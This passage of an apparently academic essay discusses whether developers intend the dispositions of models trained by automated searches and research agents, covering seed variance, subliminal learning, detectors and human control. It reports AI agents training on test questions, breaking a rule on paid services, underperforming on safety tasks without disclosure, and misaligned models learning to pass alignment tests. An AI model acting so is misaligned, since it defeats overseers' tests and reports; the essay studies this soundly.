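The sycophancy of the GPT-4o update does not meet the first condition, because OpenAI's staff did not aim for it. It is less clear whether they tolerated it. Expert testers' doubts about the update were a warning, but the testers were far from predicting that the model would flatter people. The case therefore falls between the second and third rows of the table, and the staff can reasonably be criticized for not knowing more than they did. If OpenAI had understood the problem and left the update in place, it would have been tolerating the sycophancy from then on.

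In the third row, a result can be reliable without being intended. For example, training on a dataset full of science may produce equations in small talk every time. No one intended the Capture the Flag agents' preferred routes either.

The last row contains the machine-learning version of the wild pigs. A team wants its model to give brief answers, but a bug cuts off the ends of the training examples, and the model learns to be brief from those. The case would be closer to the climber if the team's worry about long answers had made an engineer rush, and the rushing had caused the bug. The team's wish would then have caused the brevity, but the brevity would still be an accident.

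The team might find the bug, like the model and release it anyway. Keil distinguishes unexpected events that a person can fit into her plan from those she can't, and this team can fit the model's brevity into its plan. It then intentionally releases a brief model, though it didn't intentionally train the model to be brief. If it keeps the shortened examples for the next version, brevity in that version will meet all three conditions. The same disposition can therefore be accidental in one version and intended in the next, even if both models behave the same way.

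### Leaving the method to someone else

Nobody intends every detail of what they do. In another of Bratman's examples, a skilled basketball player intends to shoot a jump shot and knows that this involves stopping on his left foot. He needn't intend that stop, because people plan at a level of abstraction that suits their skills. Partial plans work in much the same way when another party fills in the details, so a developer can intend that a model get better at arithmetic and leave the learning rate to an agent.

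The difference is that the player relies on his own training and the developer on a skill that isn't hers. Anscombe discusses a man who directs a project without seeing it. She treats what he knows about the work as practical knowledge, then asks how it can be knowledge if his workers don't carry out his orders. A developer whose agent works overnight has the same problem until she reads the log.

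Could she avoid it by not caring about the method at all? Keil argues that there are no "stoic" intentions, his term for intentions to bring about a result while accepting any incident that leads to it. He reasons that accepting even unforeseeable routes would blur the line between what we do and what happens to us. That seems right for most delegation, because the person's intention usually has limits she hasn't stated. Someone who tells an agent to raise a score by any means, for example, will usually object when it trains on the test questions, as MiniMax M2.5 did in PostTrainBench.

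One way to find those limits is to imagine the methods the agent might plausibly use, and ask whether she would accept each as a way of doing what she asked. Three methods for the arithmetic task show how the answers can differ:

- The agent trains the model on worked solutions. She accepts this without a second thought, and the thousand small decisions inside it don't matter.
- It rewards correct answers, and the model begins to produce very long chains of reasoning, as SmolLM3 did after its release. She intended the better arithmetic but not the long-windedness.
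- It trains on the test questions. The score rises and the model is no better at arithmetic, so she hasn't got what she intended.

A researcher may tell an agent what she wants and let it decide how to achieve it. She has delegated too much if the methods her instructions allow differ in something she cares about and she hasn't settled that difference herself. The agent then decides part of what she gets as well as how to produce it. The amount of work delegated is a poor guide to whether this has happened, because an agent may write 10,000 lines of code without making such a choice, or make one by changing a single reward.

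A model's dispositions can stop being intended after relatively little delegation, because two training methods can produce equal test scores and quite different behavior. Delegating the execution will rarely have this effect, but delegating the strategy often can. In AutoRL, where agents may rewrite a coding model's rewards during training, people who approve the task intend to make the model better at programming. If a new reward also made the model less candid about tests it had failed, they would not have intended that.

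When a developer lets an agent decide what the goal means, she almost by definition doesn't intend the specific disposition that results. Davidson's essay *Intending* describes a man who boards a plane marked "London" to get to England and lands in London, Ontario. He intentionally boarded the plane marked "London", but he didn't intentionally board a plane to Ontario. Similarly, a developer who asks only for "a more useful model" may get one that agrees with everybody, because that is what the agent took "useful" to mean. She intended to get a useful model, but she didn't intend to get one that agrees with everybody.

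### No intentions in a search algorithm

If no person intended a disposition, the machine might have intended it, or nobody might have. For search algorithms, it is much more plausible that nobody did.

In the dropout schedule that population-based training found for the translation model, the rate climbed a second time. We can learn from the log that workers with higher rates were scoring better at that stage and that weaker workers copied them. This caused the climb, but it wasn't a reason on which anyone acted, so Anscombe's question doesn't apply.

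Bratman's account leads to the same conclusion. A population-based search has no end for which it works out further means, and it never settles on anything that then rules out other options. Bayesian optimisation is a slightly harder case because it makes predictions and sometimes explores, but in its simple version it commits to nothing beyond the next trial. Describing it as curious about an unexplored region adds nothing, because the formula already gives the next choice exactly.

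The developers do have intentions here. In another of Bratman's variations, a shooter faces one target and knows that it is either number 1 or number 2, but the label is on the back. He hits it, and it turns out to be number 1. He has intentionally hit one of the two targets, though he hasn't intentionally hit number 1. Similarly, developers who run a search aim at whichever settings will score best. They intentionally find a high-scoring schedule, but they don't intentionally find one with a second climb. Nor do they intentionally produce any disposition that comes with the winning run, unless they also tested for it.

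### Whether a research agent intends

Research agents need separate treatment. The strongest support for ascribing intentions to them comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose view *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) summarises for readers interested in AI. Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics, which is enough for a rock on a slope. The design stance assumes that a thing will work as designed, which is how most people deal with a computer. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent and predicts that it will act on the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation.

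On this view, whether a system is an agent depends on the observer, but how well a given observer can predict it by treating it as an agent is an objective fact. The stance works well for research agents. An example is the Athanor agent that checked for repetitive answers and then changed the training software. Supposing that the agent wanted a better result and suspected that repetition was the obstacle helps a great deal in predicting this behavior. Nobody could have predicted it from the physics of the processors, and knowing that the model produces likely next tokens would not have helped much.

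Bratman's theory supports the ascription in a different way, because it identifies intentions by their function. A research agent can adopt an end, choose means to it, keep a record that guides its work hours later, and coordinate with other agents, as Anthropic's nine did through a shared forum. PostTrainBench agents also rarely changed strategy. This fits the theory's view that intentions should resist reconsideration, though a good planner would reopen a plan that isn't working.

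The main objection is that these commitments are fragile. GPT-5.1 Codex Max broke the rule about paid services hours after noting it, probably because the rule had dropped out of the text it could read. If an intention stops constraining the agent once a note disappears, it looks like a feature of the note. But people also forget their intentions. Bratman describes intending to stop at a bookstore on the way home, knowing that he may well forget once he is on his bicycle, and he counts this as a real intention. The agent's lapse shows that it is unreliable, but doesn't show that it never intended anything.

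Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different difficulty in a comment on the summary of Dennett. Even if the intentional stance has predicted a system's behaviour so far, that doesn't explain why it should keep working in situations unlike any we have observed. jbkjr replied that we can require the predictions to hold in new situations too, and agreed that justifying them takes further assumptions about how the system works inside. This keeps the concept usable, but developers still have to justify the predictions. Describing an agent as wanting higher scores may fit its behaviour during ten hours on a benchmark, but not when someone gives it a real product to improve.

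In the same discussion another commenter, Chris_Leong, pointed to a metal ball that seems to move with a purpose because somebody is steering it with a magnet. Critics could say that a research agent is like the ball, since it has no commitments of its own and pursues whatever goal it is given. The comparison fails in one respect, because the magnet determines every movement of the ball, while the agent has to work out how to carry out its instructions. Employees also take many of their ends from an employer, and nobody concludes that they have no intentions at work. But an employee can refuse or resign because she cares about something else, and it is less clear that a research agent has anything comparable. The objection is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt that the agent has ends of its own than to doubt that it intends the steps it takes.

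Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that AI systems lack the kind of intentions on which much of the law depends. They propose holding the people and companies behind the systems to objective standards of conduct, so that no one can lower their duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one. This is a good rule even if their premise is wrong. If AI agents did have intentions, companies would have the same incentive to use them to avoid responsibility, and a court would find an agent's intentions at least as hard to establish as a person's.

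It seems reasonable to say that research agents have intentions in a limited, functional sense, mostly about the steps of the task. This does not mean that the agent intended the trained model's dispositions. The three conditions apply to agents as they do to developers. When Claude trained models to be less deceptive in Anthropic's August project, lower deception was the stated target and the method achieved it, so we could say that both the people and the agent intended the result. When an agent changes a reward to get past a plateau and the model becomes curt as a side effect, neither the agent nor its developers aimed at curtness. When a disposition appears in nobody's instructions, log or tests, usually neither the developers nor the agent intended it.

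People may be responsible for a disposition even if none of them intended it. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Sven Nyholm (2018) accepts that self-driving cars and military robots exercise a kind of agency. He argues that they do so in collaboration with the people who initiate, supervise and manage what they do, and that we should look for responsibility among those people. It matters who can start or stop the machine, who can monitor and update it, and who understands how it works.

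A team that runs a research agent meets this description, at least formally, because it sets the task, can stop the run, and decides whether to release the model. It can therefore be held responsible for a curt or sycophantic model that neither the team nor the agent intended. Nyholm's argument is weaker where supervision is nominal, for example where people approve an agent's changes without being able to tell how those changes will affect the model. A separate debate about meaningful human control concerns how much knowledge and power a supervisor needs.

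## What selection by a metric leaves undecided

When a team trains a hundred models and keeps the highest scorer, whether it has chosen that model's dispositions depends on how closely each disposition correlates with the score. If candid and sycophantic models score equally well, ranking by score can't separate them, and the team gets whichever kind happens to come first.

### Keeping the best of a hundred runs

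Suppose the runs share one pipeline and differ only in the random seed, which determines random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Let ρ be the correlation across runs between the score on the metric and the level of some trait, and let σ be the standard deviation of the trait across runs. If the relation is linear, runs that score *z* standard deviations above the mean have trait levels that average ρσ*z* above the trait's mean.

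The best of *N* runs lies well above the average score. The expected distance, in standard deviations, is *e_N*, the expected largest value among *N* random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected shift in the trait is therefore

$$E[T_{\text{best}}]-\mu_T=\rho\,\sigma\,e_N$$

where μ with the subscript *T* is the trait's average over all runs. For 100 runs, *e_N* is about 2.5. With a correlation of 0 the expected shift is zero, however many runs the team trains. With a correlation of 0.3 it is 0.3 × 2.5, or 0.75 standard deviations.

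To put this in concrete terms, say the models give sycophantic replies 15 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the correlation is 0.3, the expected figure for the winner is 18 per cent. The winner's actual figure could still be almost anything in the original range, because the variance that remains is

$$\text{Var}(T_{\text{best}})=\sigma^2\,(1-\rho^2+\rho^2 v_N)$$

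where *v_N* is the variance of the largest draw, about 0.18 for 100 runs. This comes to 93 per cent of the original variance, so the standard deviation falls only from 4 points to about 3.85. There is still roughly a one in five chance that the winner is less sycophantic than the average run. Training more models changes little, since *e_N* grows slowly. It is about 3.2 for 1,000 runs and 3.9 for 10,000.

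The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, that scores follow a normal distribution, and that the trait rises or falls steadily with the score, with the same scatter at every level. Runs aren't independent if the search uses earlier results to choose later ones. The highest-scoring runs may also differ from the rest, for instance because they trained on the test questions, and then a correlation that is weak overall can be strong among them. ρ also depends on which runs are included. If the search varies the weight of users' ratings in the reward as well as the seed, score and sycophancy may be much more strongly correlated than when only the seed changes.

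### Equal scores and different models

The best-known evidence comes from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, in which McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs started from the same BERT weights and used the same data, and differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small final layer.

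On ordinary test sentences, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. The researchers then used sentences designed to catch models that rely on a shortcut, such as assuming that one sentence implies another if it contains all the other's words. That shortcut fails when subject and object change places, since "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. Accuracy on these swaps ranged from 0 to 66 per cent and averaged 19, where guessing would give 50. Performance was reasonably consistent across the models in five of the six main categories of test sentence.

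McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can settle at many low points of the loss that fit the training data equally well, and that chance decides which one a run reaches. Later work by Juneja and co-workers fits this explanation. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports their finding that the models which used grammar and the models which used the shortcut lie in separate basins, or valleys, of the loss. A trait like this is closer to a random choice between two outcomes than to a quantity that varies continuously around an average. If the score carries no information about which basin a run is in, choosing runs by score doesn't change the odds of getting either kind of model.

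D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed. Accuracy on the standard test averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the standard test was at best a weak predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated images.

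The same group measured the correlation used in the selection formula. For 30 copies of a larger classifier, the rank correlation between accuracy on the standard test and accuracy on photographs of objects in unusual settings was 0.47, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.13 to 0.71. The copies' accuracy on those photographs had a standard deviation of half a point. If we treat the rank correlation as an ordinary one, keeping the best of the 30 on the standard test would raise accuracy on the unusual photographs by 0.47 × 2.04 × 0.5, or about half a point.

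D'Amour and colleagues also measured something closer to a disposition, namely how much models relied on stereotypes about men's and women's jobs. They trained five versions of BERT from different seeds and fine-tuned each one 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All the resulting models were between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent accurate, but their reliance on the stereotypes varied substantially.

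Part of the winner's lead on the metric may be luck. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports on 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the smaller version of BERT. The top 15 per cent of runs on the validation set averaged only 0.09 points above the mean on the test set, where the standard deviation was 0.80 points. The top 15 per cent of a normal distribution average about 1.55 standard deviations above the mean, so the implied correlation between the two scores is only about 0.07. A metric that predicts so little about new examples of the same task is unlikely to predict much about a disposition. The two scores were more closely related for the larger version of BERT.

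### Seeds, data order and settings in newer models

Newer language models also vary with the seed, including in how they respond to harmful requests. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on collections of harmless instructions, five times each with different seeds, then sent the resulting models 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a model fulfilled 73 per cent of the requests with one seed and 82 per cent with another. Some of that gap may arise because the models normally pick words partly by chance, but results still varied between seeds when the researchers removed this randomness.

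Political attitudes also vary with the seed, and the training method affects how much. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) covers three models and five sequences of post-training, each with three seeds. The typical standard deviation between seeds in agreement with Democratic views ranged from 0.012 to 0.076. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make the preferred answer in a pair more likely, generally reduced the variation. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's own attempts at a prompt, may increase it because those attempts are partly random.

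Today's large systems may vary less across seeds than BERT did. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token predictions of models trained from different seeds. Late in training, the larger models' predictions grew more alike again, while the smaller models' never did. However, the models agreed less reliably on rare words and content words than on common grammatical words, and a disposition may show mostly in the rare and content words.

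The order of the training data can leave a difference between models that no test detects at the time. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly trained model with one billion parameters. Each copy was trained on another 500 million tokens from a different source, such as web pages, mathematics or texts about safety, and all six then received identical fine-tuning. They then scored within about one point of each other on following instructions, refusing harmful requests and general ability, so a developer comparing them would have had no reason to prefer one.

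The researchers next put every copy through the same DPO training. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the copy trained last on web pages, compared with 24.0 in the copy trained last on safety texts. The safety texts protected the model only if they came at the end, and the effect almost vanished when they made up a tiny fraction of all the training data. A company that does most of its pretraining before introducing such texts might therefore see little of the effect. Still, the variation came from a choice about data, not from chance, and the usual tests could not reveal that choice.

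### Side effects of the metric

Repeating a run with new seeds can distinguish chance from a side effect, because chance makes otherwise identical runs differ, while a side effect shifts them all in the same direction. D'Amour and colleagues similarly distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failures, where a model must learn something unwanted to do well on the training distribution. They cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous.

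In the DPO experiment, every web-trained copy lost much of its refusal as a side effect, since nobody was training it to comply. The same thing happened when Lu and colleagues used GRPO, with a reward unrelated to safety, to teach two of the copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both learned it equally well, so a search that compared them by their arithmetic would have found no difference, but the web-trained copy lost far more of its refusals than the safety-trained one.

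In Fraser and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning models on harmless instructions had the side effect of making them more willing to fulfil unsafe requests. This happened with every combination of model and data, but the size of the increase varied with the random seed. To find the cause, the researchers kept the questions but replaced the human-written answers with the model's own. The increase was then much smaller, which suggests that it came mainly from content that was new to the model and less from the mechanics of fine-tuning.

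Training can also have side effects far beyond the training task. In *emergent misalignment*, narrow training on harmful material, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses one explanation, that a language model learns to simulate many characters and the narrow training shifts its usual assistant character towards a darker type. It also tests a second explanation, that the training damages the model's ability to keep its characters distinct. Either way, a developer who measured only code quality would not see the change.

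In the selection formula, a side effect of this kind changes the average μ before any selection. Keeping the best of 100 runs can't undo the change if the trait has little correlation with the score. A side effect can also enter through the correlation ρ, when the highest-scoring runs score well partly because of the unwanted trait. For example, a model's flattery can earn it good ratings from users.

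### Habits that come from the agent

A research agent brings its own default strategies and data preferences to a run. Wang and colleagues found that the datasets chosen by two runs of the same agent overlapped no more when the runs trained the same base model (0.23) than when they trained different ones (0.25). The choice of data therefore seems to depend more on the agent than on what the model needs. One agent used only code in its final training set, although it was supposed to improve the model in five subjects.

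Agents also write training data. The workflows that Yu and colleagues gave their agent let it rewrite examples, invent new ones and collect answers from another model. Across the recorded sessions, the agent synthesised data 22 times with the data workflow and 4 times without it. A developer can read the examples and remove any that look wrong, but some experiments suggest that a model's traits can pass through data even when a reader would find no trace of them there.

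This is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure and repeat it:

1. The researchers tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. They ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
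4. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on what is left, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes names cats much more often than before. One proposed mechanism depends on the few places in a list where teachers with different traits would predict different numbers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which hiding those places from the student mostly removed the effect.

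Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. Their experiments used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A hyperparameter called the rank sets the size of the addition. With a teacher model that favoured wolves, the student's rate of naming wolves rose from 8.9 per cent to 50.4 at rank 32, but only to 9.1 at rank 4 and 22.0 at rank 256. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights, and mostly disappeared when they changed the system prompt between training and testing. At rank 32, leaving the prompt out lowered the rate to 12.9 per cent.

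These are good reasons to doubt that subliminal learning is a dependable channel. They are less reassuring about automated pipelines, because rank is the kind of setting an agent chooses for other reasons. Wang and colleagues let their agents choose it, within a fixed range, along with the learning rate and batch size. Whether a trait passes to the student may then depend on a rank that the agent picked to raise a test score.

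In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Kim and Choi had a student model write lists of invented words or decimal numbers, which a judge model with a favourite animal scored. The student trained with GRPO on its own lists and the scores, without reading any text the judge wrote. Judges favoured invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and numbers of a certain size.

Kim and Choi tried 48 combinations of student, type of judge, type of list and pair of animals. They excluded two and established a shift towards the judge's animal in 17 of the rest. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7 per cent and often making no detectable difference to which animal the student named. When they removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges differed, the shift disappeared. With judges that favoured rude,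 harsh or persuasive answers, the students' answers did show those undesirable dispositions.

Hidden traits usually transfer only when the teacher or judge shares a base model with the student. Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges of another model family, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that transfer between different models is possible when the training questions cover a wide range of subjects. A Claude agent that trains a small Google model on number puzzles is therefore unlikely to pass on hidden traits. The risk is higher when a company uses a model to write or score training data for another version built on the same base, or when the data is broad, as post-training data usually is.

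In all these experiments, researchers gave the teacher or judge its trait on purpose. The results show how a research agent could pass on a disposition, but don't establish that one has done so in ordinary development. An agent's habits can also affect the result more directly, by changing how well it does each part of the job. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done weaker work on some safety research tasks without disclosing it.

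### Measuring more traits

Developers can reply that the solution is to measure more. If selecting by the metric doesn't determine how sycophantic a model is, they can test for sycophancy and take the result into account. The selection formula works just as well with a behavioural test. If the test has a correlation of 0.8 with the real disposition, keeping the run that scores best out of 100 moves the disposition by 0.8 × 2.5, or 2 standard deviations.

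Underspecification means that many runs score about equally well, so a team can choose among them by behaviour without giving up much performance. D'Amour and colleagues also found that requiring the right behaviour need not lower the standard score. Suppose the trait and the metric are uncorrelated, and the team takes the 10 highest scorers out of 100 and keeps the one that does best on the trait. On average, that model is 1.5 standard deviations better than the typical run on the trait and 1.7 on the metric, compared with 0 and 2.5 if the team simply picks the top scorer. McCoy and colleagues' models all scored within 1.2 points of each other, so choosing among them by behaviour would have lowered the score very little.

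*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) used simple tests to choose among the checkpoints of one pretraining run. After identical post-training, the checkpoint from 4.5 trillion tokens reasoned better on unfamiliar tasks than the final one and was harder to trick by writing the first words of its answer for it. Further pretraining had improved performance on familiar tasks without producing these benefits.

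Each trait a team selects for leaves fewer runs to choose from. If the team wants a model that ranks in the better half of runs on each of several unrelated traits, 100 runs leave about 50 candidates after one requirement, 6 after four, and fewer than one after seven. A company that can afford a single full-sized run can select only among that run's checkpoints or among small trial runs.

Test results may also conflict. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports on a model fine-tuned on school mathematics. It was considerably safer than the original model on one benchmark of harmful requests and less safe on another. Either benchmark alone would have led a team to a confident conclusion. Lu and colleagues' six copies present a different problem, because they passed the same tests and the difference emerged only with further training.

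The hardest case is a trait that nobody tests for, as happened with sycophancy at OpenAI. Even a developer who suspects that a teacher model has passed on a trait may test for the wrong one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) examined 30 favourite colours and found that a teacher's preference for one colour can increase the student's preference for related colours, sometimes by more than for the teacher's own colour. Methods that start from the weights may help. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identifies traits without the training data by comparing the changes that fine-tuning made to the student with directions in the base model that represent particular words. So far this works for traits that a word can name, such as a preference for an animal.

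### Selecting by a test and training on it

Developers who have a test for a disposition can use it to choose among finished models or make it part of the reward. The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that only the first is a good idea. In its example, one training method in ten produces an aligned model, and a test passes 90 per cent of aligned models and 10 per cent of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones pass, and so do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. A developer who trains models with randomly chosen methods until one passes therefore has a 50 per cent chance of an aligned model, after between five and six attempts on average.

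If the developer instead adds a term to the loss that penalises failing the test, training adjusts the weights until the model passes. The post assumes that every misaligned model that fails has weights close to those of a misaligned model that passes. Training then probably finds that nearby model, and the chance of alignment stays at about 10 per cent. The post compares the two methods to two people who each want to give money to a French speaker. One stops strangers in the street and asks them to translate a sentence. The other puts the sentence on a poster beforehand, which lets people who know no French look up the translation.

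A model that passes a test can still be unlikely to be aligned. If one model in a hundred is aligned and aligned models are twice as likely as the others to pass, a pass raises the chance that a model is aligned from 1 to about 2 per cent. A commenter on the post also pointed out that training ideas tend to succeed or fail together, since many of them work if alignment is easy and almost none do if it is hard. Trying again is of little use if alignment is hard.

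A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, disputes the conclusion that training on a test is always worse. It starts from Bayes' rule in the form

$$\frac{P(A\mid \text{pass})}{P(\neg A\mid \text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid A)}{P(\text{pass}\mid \neg A)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)}$$

where *A* means that the model is aligned. Training on the test usually lowers the first factor on the right, because more misaligned models learn to pass. It may also raise the second, if rewarding good behaviour early in training produces more models that really are aligned. In the worked example, selection gives odds of 9 × 1/9, or even odds. If training on the test made it worthless as a test but raised the share of aligned models from 10 to 60 per cent, the developer would do better by training on it.

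The reply is right that the outcome depends on both factors. Anthropic's August project is evidence that the second factor can rise, because training against deception also improved behaviour in a separate audit. That evidence depends on the audit being separate from the training. A developer who trains on every available test cannot independently check whether the share of aligned models went up or the models merely learned to pass, so the practical course is to train on some tests and hold others back.

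Automated search makes it harder to hold a test back, because most searches fall between selecting with the test and training on it. Random search with a pass mark is pure selection. Bayesian optimisation learns from past results, so with enough trials it can find settings that happen to suit the test. Population-based training keeps training copies of the models that pass, which is closer to training on the test even though the test never enters the loss. A research agent that can read the failed answers may even write training examples to correct them. If the agent sees the results of a behavioural test after every run, developers should treat that test as part of training and keep another one that the agent never sees.

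## What carries human intention through an automated pipeline

A developer's aim can still shape the result when an agent does nearly all the work, for example through a test that the agent never sees. Developers can also write a specification, turn it into a metric, store a researcher's judgement where agents can consult it, or keep the power to stop a run. How well any of these works depends on what it takes to control a system that one doesn't operate step by step, a question philosophers have discussed mostly in connection with weapons.

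### Tracking and tracing

Many of the governments and scholars who debated autonomous weapons agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over them, but had no detailed theory of what this meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for such control, called tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The system would have to behave differently if the reasons or the facts were different, so correct behaviour so far isn't enough. The two philosophers illustrate this with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier had learned to detect the snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

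Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also realise that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. This person may be far away and may have made the decisive choice long before the system produces its results.

Being in the loop is not enough to satisfy either condition. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on has too little information to influence what matters. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also describe a failure in which programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will make the important decisions, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No one meets both parts of the tracing condition, so control is missing even though the group has all the knowledge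 between them.

Control in this sense doesn't guarantee a good result. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack is in control, and so is a company that deliberately trains its model to flatter people.

### Whether machines are pushing scientists out

In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti adapts the two conditions to research. A scientific method meets the tracking condition if it responds to the standards that scientists in the field accept. It meets the tracing condition if at least one scientist can explain, by those standards, how it produced its result. Ratti treats control as a matter of degree, which grows as a method meets the two conditions more fully. Control doesn't guarantee success, since scientists may follow a method well and find that it is a bad one.

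Ratti is answering Paul Humphreys, a philosopher who held that computational science uses methods that "push humans away from the centre of the epistemological enterprise". Humphreys starts from the fact that a neural network constructs its own internal representations. One feature may be spread over many nodes while each node contributes to many features, so the parts of the network don't correspond to the concepts of any discipline. Scientists could stay in charge if they could translate these representations into their own terms. But some processes are opaque to us because our nature makes it impossible for us to know everything relevant about them. Humphreys thinks the machine becomes a new scientific authority where translation fails.

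Ratti replies first that opacity rules out only some goals. In cancer genomics, nobody can turn a large model into an explanation of how a tumour develops, because its parts don't translate into relations between genes and cells. The same model can still sort tumours into molecular classes, which scientists can check against clinical and laboratory measurements. Ratti's second reply is that people make many choices around the opaque part, when they define the problem, prepare the data and decide how to measure performance. These choices often involve conflicting values. Adding medical data from an underserved area may make a dataset more representative but leave it full of gaps, and no standard procedure settles whether representativeness or completeness matters more.

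The first reply applies well to dispositions, because a team can find out whether a model admits its mistakes without understanding its weights. The second is weaker for an automated pipeline, because Ratti relies on judgements that "only human users, in fact, exercise", and research agents now choose training data and rewrite rewards. Automating the outer loop removes people from the choices he offers as evidence of their control. Humphreys may therefore be more accurate about these pipelines than about the science he was describing.

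Ratti claims that humans have only partial control. He observes that machine learning draws biologists away from explanation and towards prediction and classification, because its models are good at those. Research agents could similarly lead their developers to prefer aims that an agent can make progress on overnight.

### Specifications and the models that apply them

Suppose developers want a model to admit when it is uncertain, so that people know when to check an answer before acting on it. That reason is important because it settles cases the developers didn't mention. For example, the model should tell someone who asks about a drug dose of any doubt, but it doesn't need to do so when asked for a limerick.

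Anthropic and OpenAI have both put this aim in writing. Anthropic wants Claude to acknowledge uncertainty when it is relevant and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, according to its specification for the model, which it calls a constitution. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

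A document changes no weights until someone, or some model, turns it into training data or rewards. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, AI does most of this work:

1. A model answers a prompt, criticises its answer in the light of a written principle, and revises it. Developers fine-tune the model on the revised answers.
2. The fine-tuned model writes pairs of answers to further prompts.
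3. A model reads each pair together with a principle and picks the answer that fits the principle better.
4. Developers train a preference model on these choices, and it supplies the reward for reinforcement learning.

Under the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude also writes conversations in which the constitution would matter and ranks possible responses to them. OpenAI introduced a related method, deliberative alignment, in December 2024. A model is given the relevant safety rules and reasons about them as it answers, and a second model that can read the rules scores the answers. Developers then train the model on the good examples with the rules removed from the prompt, so that it learns to recall them.

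In both methods, people write the principles and AI makes the individual judgements. The pipeline meets the tracking condition only if rewriting a principle would change those judgements in the right way. A team can check this roughly by reversing a principle and seeing whether the judge model's choices reverse too.

The wish for honest uncertainty can still be lost at the third step. The judge can detect doubt in an answer, but often can't determine whether the doubt is warranted, because that depends on the other model's knowledge. If the judge rewards phrases such as "I may be wrong", the other model will learn to add them everywhere, and users will learn to skip them. Developers could give the judge more evidence by having the model answer the same question ten times. If the answers vary widely, the model should express doubt, and if all ten agree, it probably needn't. This only partly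 solves the problem, because a model can give the same wrong answer ten times.

Researchers have measured how far finished models conform to specifications. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) audited 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements of intended behaviour and found gaps in compliance of up to 20 per cent. They used the developers' own models as judges, which sets a low bar, because a company's model should at least satisfy the company's rules when another of its models is the judge. *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (2025) tested twelve models in situations where two legitimate principles conflict. The models behaved clearly differently in more than 70,000 of these situations. OpenAI's models broke their own specification far more often in the situations where models disagreed most.

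These results suggest that some human intention is lost before training begins. If a text requires both candour about doubt and clear, useful answers, but doesn't say which takes priority, the judge model makes that choice thousands of times in steps that no person reads.

### What metrics and rubrics leave out

To compare runs, a team has to reduce its specification to numbers. It may use a metric or a rubric (a list of criteria on which a person or a model scores each answer). This step can reverse the team's original aim.

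On a test of 100 questions with four options each and one point per correct answer, a model that knows 60 answers and guesses at the other 40 gets about 10 of the guesses right and scores about 70. If it admits that it doesn't know those 40, it scores 60. A search that keeps the top scorer will therefore keep the model that guesses, whatever the specification contains.

The team can subtract a penalty *c* for each wrong answer and give nothing for an admission of ignorance. A model that has a probability *p* of being right then gains by answering only if

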